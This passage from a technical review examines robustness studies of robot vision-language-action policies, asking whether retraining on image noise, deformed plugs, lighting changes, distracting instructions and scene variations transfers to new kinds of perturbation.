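| Changing image noise | 68.6 → 68.6 | 95.6 → 95.0 | 90.6 → 92.0 |

For OpenVLA, average success over the five held-out instruction types rose from 44.85% to 55.80%. Xie and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor error bars, but the scores for individual types are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests 400 runs per type. If so, the average gain of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

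Most of the gain came from distracting text, which resembles the false commands and gibberish placed before or after the real instruction in training. The policies had therefore already learned to find the task among irrelevant words. Results for OpenVLA-OFT suggest that the false commands mattered more than the gibberish. Before retraining, this policy succeeded 95.5% of the time with gibberish in front of the instruction, but only 1.5% with a false command there and 1.8% with a description of the room. After retraining, success with the room description rose to 70.0%.

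Transfer to a new perturbation family was therefore large when that family posed the same problem as a trained one. But π0 still failed more than three-quarters of the time when the instruction began with a description of the room or of irrelevant objects.

The training schedule contributed less than exposure to the perturbations. OpenVLA reached 52.70% on held-out instructions when Xie and colleagues mixed perturbed and ordinary data in a single stage, and 51.85% when they used two stages without gradually increasing the difficulty. About 7 or 8 points of the 11-point gain remained without the full schedule, which supports the view that breadth matters.

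OpenVLA's average success under held-out image noise was 68.56% before training and 68.63% after. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness to unseen visual perturbations remains limited. But training had almost no damage to repair, because even before training, OpenVLA's success under this noise was within two points of its success on ordinary images, and the other two policies also lost little or nothing.

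The held-out noise was not very new either, since it used the same Gaussian, uniform, speckle, and salt-and-pepper operations as the training noise and differed only in changing over time. Salt-and-pepper noise was the only kind that clearly reduced OpenVLA's success before retraining. Retraining raised success under it by 6.0 points in both the static form used in training and the held-out changing form. The experiment therefore does not show whether training on one visual family helps against a different family that clearly reduces success. The only held-out test on a real arm also used changing noise, and success rose from four to five trials in ten on one task and from eight to nine on another.

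### Shifted images and randomized scenes

Image shifts and rotations do enough harm for a more useful test. Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied them to a different method that is also called RobustVLA, the reinforcement-learning RobustVLA. It lets the policy practice in simulation and adds two penalties to the usual reward for success. One penalizes sensitivity to the observation, measured by

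‖gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to s‖²,

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The other penalizes large changes in the policy's average action from one update to the next. Neither refers to a particular perturbation family, so in principle the method could protect against many kinds of image change.

The accompanying theory bounds the loss of reward by a quantity that grows with L^H, where H is the number of steps and L measures how much an error can grow in one step. With L = 1.1 and 200 steps, L^H is about 190 million, so the bound motivates the penalties but guarantees nothing useful on tasks of this length.

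The table compares success rates (%) with those of RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards only success, and OpenVLA-OFT, which learned only from demonstrations.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | Reinforcement-learning RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shift | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Image rotation | 75.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Color jitter | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Occlusion | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
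| Erased regions | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |

The average gain over RIPT-VLA is 1.7 points. Gains are largest where the policies had the most room to improve, but even there they are small, and more than half of the runs with shifted images still failed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested each task from 50 starting situations, so chance in the test runs is a minor concern, but they don't report error bars or variation between training runs. Training also adds observation noise of an unspecified type, so some of these perturbations may not have been new.

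Liu and colleagues ran a wider visual test on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. They trained policies only in ordinary scenes and tested them in scenes with random textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and instruction wording. The policy trained with all three kinds of additional data succeeded 58.2% of the time. Leaving out the pasted-in objects reduced this to 49.8%.

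That 8.4-point difference is more informative than the 12.2-point gap between the full method and the published π0.5 score, because the published score came from a different training recipe. The smaller difference is evidence that training with added objects can help in scenes the policy has never encountered. However, some of the benefit may be close to robustness to perturbations it was trained on, since clutter looks much like pasted-in objects, and the results do not separate the effect of clutter from those of lighting, texture or table height.

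### One noise family at two budgets

Xie and colleagues also compared STRONG-VLA with Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA. The table shows success rates in percent for policies based on OpenVLA. The first three columns of figures use the perturbation sizes from Guo's tests, and the last two come from the main STRONG-VLA experiment, which used sizes Xie's group chose.

| Test | OpenVLA, Guo's sizes | RobustVLA, Guo's sizes | STRONG-VLA, Guo's sizes | OpenVLA, Xie's sizes | STRONG-VLA, Xie's sizes |
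|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian image noise | 0.8 | 60.9 | 1.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Color jitter | 31.0 | 38.1 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Image rotation | 22.3 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 49.0 |
| Image shift | 42.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 25.3 | 39.5 |

STRONG-VLA trained on Gaussian noise and succeeded 65.0% of the time under such noise in its own test. In a comparison using exactly Guo's noise level, a standard deviation of 0.2745 on a scale from 0 to 1 (70 on the usual 255-level brightness scale), it succeeded 1.0% of the time, practically the same as OpenVLA without robustness training. Xie's own test of STRONG-VLA used an "intermediate" difficulty, without a stated standard deviation. That noise was almost harmless, since OpenVLA succeeded 65.5% of the time under it before any robustness training.

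Training on a family can therefore leave a policy unprotected against larger perturbations from the same family. RobustVLA solved 60.9% of the tasks from the images with strong noise, so those images still held enough information for the task. Xie and colleagues attribute RobustVLA's advantage to stronger noise in training. The result also depends on the policy. At the same noise level, STRONG-VLA's training raised π0's success from 51.4% to 81.3%, perhaps because π0 could already handle many of the noisy images.

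Other rows need more caution. The scores for OpenVLA and RobustVLA at Guo's sizes match, to the decimal, those that Guo and colleagues published, so Xie's group seems to have reused them instead of rerunning the policies. The two groups may have implemented the perturbations differently. For instance, the comparison's color jitter settings list only brightness, contrast and saturation, while Guo's color jitter also changes sharpness. Part of STRONG-VLA's 31-point lead under color jitter could therefore come from an easier test. A shared set of perturbed tasks, such as the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, would avoid this problem.

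Testing at a single noise level can also make the same training look almost useless or very effective. Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on π0 at a range of image noise levels and found that it gained 1.9 points when the noise was 3.9% of the maximum and 74.7 points when it was 35%. With noise in the action channel, the gain grew from 1.3 points at a noise level of 0.5% to 8.7 points at 5%.

Two tests with the same noise value may not be equally difficult. π0 failed completely when Guo and colleagues increased action noise to 0.1, but it succeeded 77.5% of the time when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The groups may have measured actions on different scales, or the noise in Guo's test may have been a steady offset instead of random errors.

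## Object shapes, placements and scenes

A robot that moves to a new workplace may encounter objects of different shapes, a table of a different height or lamps of a different color. Engineers can fix a policy for any one of these changes by simulating the change or recording demonstrations under it. If the failures these changes cause have a common source, one fix should also help with the next object or room; otherwise, engineers will have to repeat the work each time.

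### One deformed plug and another

Goel and colleagues came close to testing this with their deformed USB plugs. Their method, Geometric Red-Teaming, represents an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles and gives each triangle a matrix that specifies how it should stretch and turn. A solver then finds the positions of the triangles' corners that minimize

(mismatch between triangles and matrices)² + λ · (movement of the fixed points)²,

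where λ determines how firmly the fixed points stay in place. The program adjusts the matrices until the movable points reach their targets. Neighboring triangles share corners, so moving a few points bends the surrounding surface instead of pulling out a spike. On the plug, a dense set of fixed points preserves the head that enters the socket, and the deformation affects the rest, including the part that the gripper holds.

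The search tests ten shapes in each of ten rounds, which takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card. An optional budget limits the average distance that the movable points travel. If the average is 4 millimeters and the budget is 3, the program multiplies every displacement by 0.75. For plug insertion, the worst shapes cut the success rate by 74% of its original value without the budget and by 61% with it, so the failures do not depend on extreme deformations.

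The researchers picked two damaging shapes, CS-1 and CS-2, for retraining. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train one policy on the ordinary plug and CS-1, and another on the ordinary plug and CS-2. In simulation, success rose from 25.0% to 87.8% on CS-1 and from 45.0% to 93.8% on CS-2. They then printed both shapes in plastic and tested the policies on a real arm, with 40 trials per shape. The table gives the success rates in percent.

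| Policy on the real arm | Ordinary plug | CS-1 | CS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| Retrained on CS-1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | Not reported |
| Retrained on CS-2 | 95.0 | Not reported | 82.5 |

The two figures that would show transfer are also missing from the paper's appendix. On their project website, Goel and colleagues show each retrained policy only with its own deformed plug and the ordinary one. They conclude that retraining improves robustness without overfitting, but each policy was trained on both of those shapes.

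The missing result is hard to guess because the policy receives no information about the plug's shape. Its inputs are the arm's joint positions, the gripper's position and a slightly noisy target position. It therefore cannot choose a technique to suit each plug, although it has a memory and might infer from the arm's movements that something is wrong.

Suppose the socket accepts a plug that arrives up to 1 millimeter off center. CS-1 sits crooked in the gripper, which puts its tip 1.5 millimeters too far left, and CS-2's tip is 1.5 millimeters too far right. A policy that aims at the center succeeds only with the ordinary plug. After retraining on CS-1, the policy could aim 0.75 millimeters to the right. The ordinary plug and CS-1 would then both arrive 0.75 millimeters off center and go in, but CS-2 would be off by 2.25 millimeters instead of 1.5. The four-legged robot that learned to resist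 leftward pushes but not rightward ones showed the same pattern. If retraining on CS-1 instead taught the policy to slide the tip around until it found the opening, all three plugs would go in.

Retraining on CS-1 reduced success with the ordinary plug in simulation from 96% to 87.5%. If each rate comes from the standard 128 trials, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. A compromise in aim would explain it, because that leaves less margin for the ordinary plug, but other explanations are possible. Retraining on CS-2 did not reduce this success rate.

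Eighty more trials on the real arm, using existing plugs and policies, would fill both gaps. But with 40 trials per rate, a change from 55% would have to reach about 22 points to be distinguishable from chance, so simulation would give a clearer answer. Rerunning the search on each retrained policy would take only a few hours and would show whether retraining removed a general weakness or only one bad shape.

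Goel and colleagues also retrained a policy that does observe shape, using points that its cameras detect on surfaces. They trained it on five deformed plugs together, and its success on them rose from 31.3% to 81.3%, with no loss on the ordinary plug. Because all five were used in training, the result does not show whether the policy would also improve on deformed plugs it had not trained on. Retraining on four and testing on the fifth would measure this without requiring any new shapes.

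### From searched shapes to new objects

A search that takes hours per object is too slow to supply training shapes for hundreds of objects. *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (Goel, 2026), a master's thesis by the plug study's first author, replaces the search with CrashGen, a diffusion model, which is the type of network behind many image generators. CrashGen takes points on an object's surface as input and outputs shifts to the movable ones that should make the policy fail. Goel trained it on the results of earlier searches, and it produces a deformation in seconds. In simulation, it found damaging variants for more than 80% of the objects it was not trained on.

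Goel then retrained Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes ways to grasp an object, on a mix of original objects and CrashGen's variants. On held-out objects, this version outperformed a baseline trained only on the original objects by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real robot.

This result shows transfer to new objects, but only within one perturbation family, object shape. It is better evidence than the plug experiment because the test objects were new. The baseline was also fine-tuned, so the gain probably comes from the additional shapes rather than additional training. The figures don't measure whether the network also performs better under poor lighting or after a shove.

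The size of the gain is uncertain because the thesis's abstract does not specify whether 21% and 30% are percentage points or relative improvements. If the baseline succeeded 60% of the time, a relative gain of 30% would bring success to 78%, while a gain of 30 points would bring it to 90%. The same abstract gives the plug result in "percentage points", so the other figures might be relative. "Up to" also means that these are the best results, not the averages.

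The comparison with original objects also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from searching for failures. When Goel and colleagues attacked Contact-GraspNet in the earlier study, the worst shape produced by randomly deforming well-chosen points cut success by 65.1% of its original value, compared with 76.3% for the search. Random deformations can therefore be nearly as damaging, and training on them might give much of the same benefit. Testing a third version, retrained on random variants, would show how much the search adds beyond varying the shapes.

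### Colored light and a different table

Object shapes can be simulated fairly well, but what a camera sees in a new room is harder to simulate. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by editing photographs from the robot's cameras. Its method, RoboART, predicts how often a policy would succeed under a change before anyone tests the change on the robot.

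1. An image generator edits ordinary camera images to show the change, such as a blue mat on the table. A second model checks that the edit matches the request.
2. The policy's network turns each edited image into a list of numbers. The program measures how far this list lies from those of ordinary training images.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as abnormal. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of abnormal images.

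The threshold is based on the policy's success rate under ordinary conditions. That rate is near 65%, so about 35% of ordinary images should exceed the threshold. If 80% of images edited to show blue light exceed it, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies on a real arm under twelve conditions, in more than 500 trials. The conditions were three colors of light, three colors of mat, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a changed table height. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method can only find weaknesses to changes that show up in an image, so it would miss a weakness to objects that look the same but weigh more.

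They then retrained the better-predicted policy for the three conditions, out of twelve, with the lowest predicted success. Choosing from twelve conditions is a much coarser search than searching over plug shapes. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions and mixed them with the original data in a ratio of one to four.

| Condition | New demonstrations | Success after retraining |
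|---|---|---|
| Blue light, blue mat, changed table height | About 100 each | 2 to 7 times as high |
| Red and green light, red and green mats | None | 2 to 5 times as high |
| Ordinary conditions | None | Higher |
| Distracting objects, person near the table | None | Not reported |

The policy thus improved by almost as large a factor in conditions without new data as in those with it. Majumdar and colleagues call this cross-domain generalization. By the measure of distance used for the other experiments, the change is small, since a policy that has practiced in blue light is then tested in red light. All the original demonstrations used one kind of light and a pink mat, so nothing in them trained the policy to ignore color. A few hundred demonstrations with other colors could do that, whichever colors were used.

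The multiples are also harder to interpret than percentage points. A sevenfold gain requires an original success rate of at most about 14%, and a fivefold gain requires one of at most 20%. A doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. With about 20 trials per condition, one lucky grasp by the original policy can change the multiple considerably. A rise from two successes to ten is a fivefold gain, but a rise from three to ten is only a 3.3-fold gain.

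Since success also rose under ordinary conditions, some of the improvement may come from additional training. Testing a policy fine-tuned on 300 more ordinary demonstrations would show how much, and testing one fine-tuned on three randomly chosen conditions would show whether the predictions helped. But additional training alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gain under a color that was absent from retraining, because the original policy had already trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. The experiment is fairly good evidence of transfer between colors, but it did not test transfer from color to clutter, because the retests left out the distracting objects and the person.

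### Six kinds of change in training, seven in the test

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger test that includes a kind of change absent from retraining. They varied seven aspects of LIBERO tasks: the layout of objects, the external camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background and image noise. They then removed the tasks that most of the policies they tried could solve, which left 10,030.

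They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that they generated with varied scenes and instructions. They drew the variations automatically rather than searching for the most damaging ones, so this tests broad training. The runs covered six of the seven dimensions, leaving out the arm's starting position. The table compares the retrained policy with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites together. The last column is the gain divided by the original failure rate.

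| Dimension | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain, points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 | 84% |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 50% |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 | 32% |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 | 30% |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 | 28% |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Arm's starting position (not in training) | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 11% |

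Fei and colleagues describe the result as robustness to unseen variations, but for most dimensions these were new instances of a type of variation used in training. The test used different distracting objects and background textures from those in training, and camera angles that differed by 5°. The 37.2-point gain shows that a policy can learn to handle camera positions near those in training, but it doesn't show that the policy can handle a new type of variation.

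Changing the starting position is the most meaningful held-out test because it made most runs fail before retraining, leaving plenty of room for improvement. The held-out image noise in the STRONG-VLA experiment, by contrast, did almost no damage. Success rose by 8.6 points after retraining, but nearly nine in ten of the original failures remained. With 1,550 test tasks, chance in the test cannot explain a gain of that size, though another training run might give a different figure.

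Even this gain of 8.6 points depends on which original policy the retrained one is compared with. The standard OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate version for each suite, scored 31.9% under changed starting positions, slightly more than the retrained policy's 30.3%. The jointly trained version is the closer comparison if the retrained policy also handles all four suites with one set of weights, as the description of its training suggests. But the two ordinary versions differ by 10.2 points, which is more than the gain from retraining, so the gain is not firm evidence that broad training prepares a policy for a new kind of change.

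Some of the robustness to camera viewpoints comes from the wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time when the external camera moved, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 10.4% of the time. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so moving the external camera doesn't change what the wrist camera sees. Retraining may have increased the reliance on the wrist camera, as in the two-sensor example. Covering that camera before and after retraining would test this.

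### Objects in new places

The object-layout result combines two kinds of change. Some tasks add unfamiliar objects near the target, while others change the position or orientation of the target itself. Several of the original policies succeeded almost as often when distracting objects were added, but failed much more often when the target was moved.

Fei and colleagues report a single average gain of 8.9 points for tests with distracting objects and tests with moved targets, but the retraining data included only distracting objects. If the test contains about equal numbers of each, a gain of 17.8 points with distracting objects and none with moved targets would produce the same average. The figure therefore does not show that practice with distracting objects helps a robot find an object in a new place.

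The team left out moved targets because it created training runs by replaying recorded LIBERO movements in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. A recorded movement still works when a lamp changes color, but the gripper misses a bowl that has been moved 10 centimeters. The researchers considered automatically generated movements too unreliable for moved targets. Replay has much the same problem when the arm starts from a different position. The training data therefore contained many scenes that looked different but hardly any that required a different movement.

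Other tests suggest that the policies had memorized where to reach. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as with the original instruction. A policy that has learned to reach for a certain spot can ignore new wallpaper and extra cans on the table, but it fails when the target is elsewhere.

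Majumdar and colleagues found a similar limit on a real arm. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference. The demonstrations had placed objects at many different positions on the table, but this horizontal variation did not prepare the policy for a change in height. The new height also changed the objects' apparent size and position in the overhead camera's image, which may have added to the difficulty.

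Retraining at the new height helped, but they report no test at a third height. Such a test would show whether the policy had learned to judge height or had only learned to work at the second one. Their method of collecting demonstrations could help answer such questions, because a motion planner computed a new path to each object. An engineer could search for placements where a policy fails, have the planner produce successful grasps there, and retrain the policy on them. Testing the retrained policy at new heights would then measure near transfer, and testing it under changed lighting would measure far transfer.

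### Several changes at once

A new room usually differs from the training environment in more than one way, which may include the light, the background and the camera position. A policy that tolerates each change separately may not tolerate them together. Fei and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, running 2,000 trials for each change and each pair of changes.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate without any change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₁ the rate under both. If the two changes reduced success independently, each would multiply it by a fixed factor, and the result would be

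s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀.

For example, if success is 95% without changes and 60% under either change alone, independent effects would give 0.6 · 0.6 / 0.95, or about 38%, under both. The researchers' measure of interaction is negative when the actual rate is lower than this prediction. It was consistently negative across the pairs, so the combinations were harder than the separate results implied.

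Testing repairs separately can therefore overstate how well a policy will do in a new room. Suppose a retrained policy keeps 90% of its successes under each of six changes. If the effects were independent, all six together would leave it with 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its original success rate, and negative interactions would lower that further. Fei and colleagues ran the paired tests on OpenVLA-OFT without the additional training, so their results do not show whether training on many kinds of change also helps a policy handle combinations.
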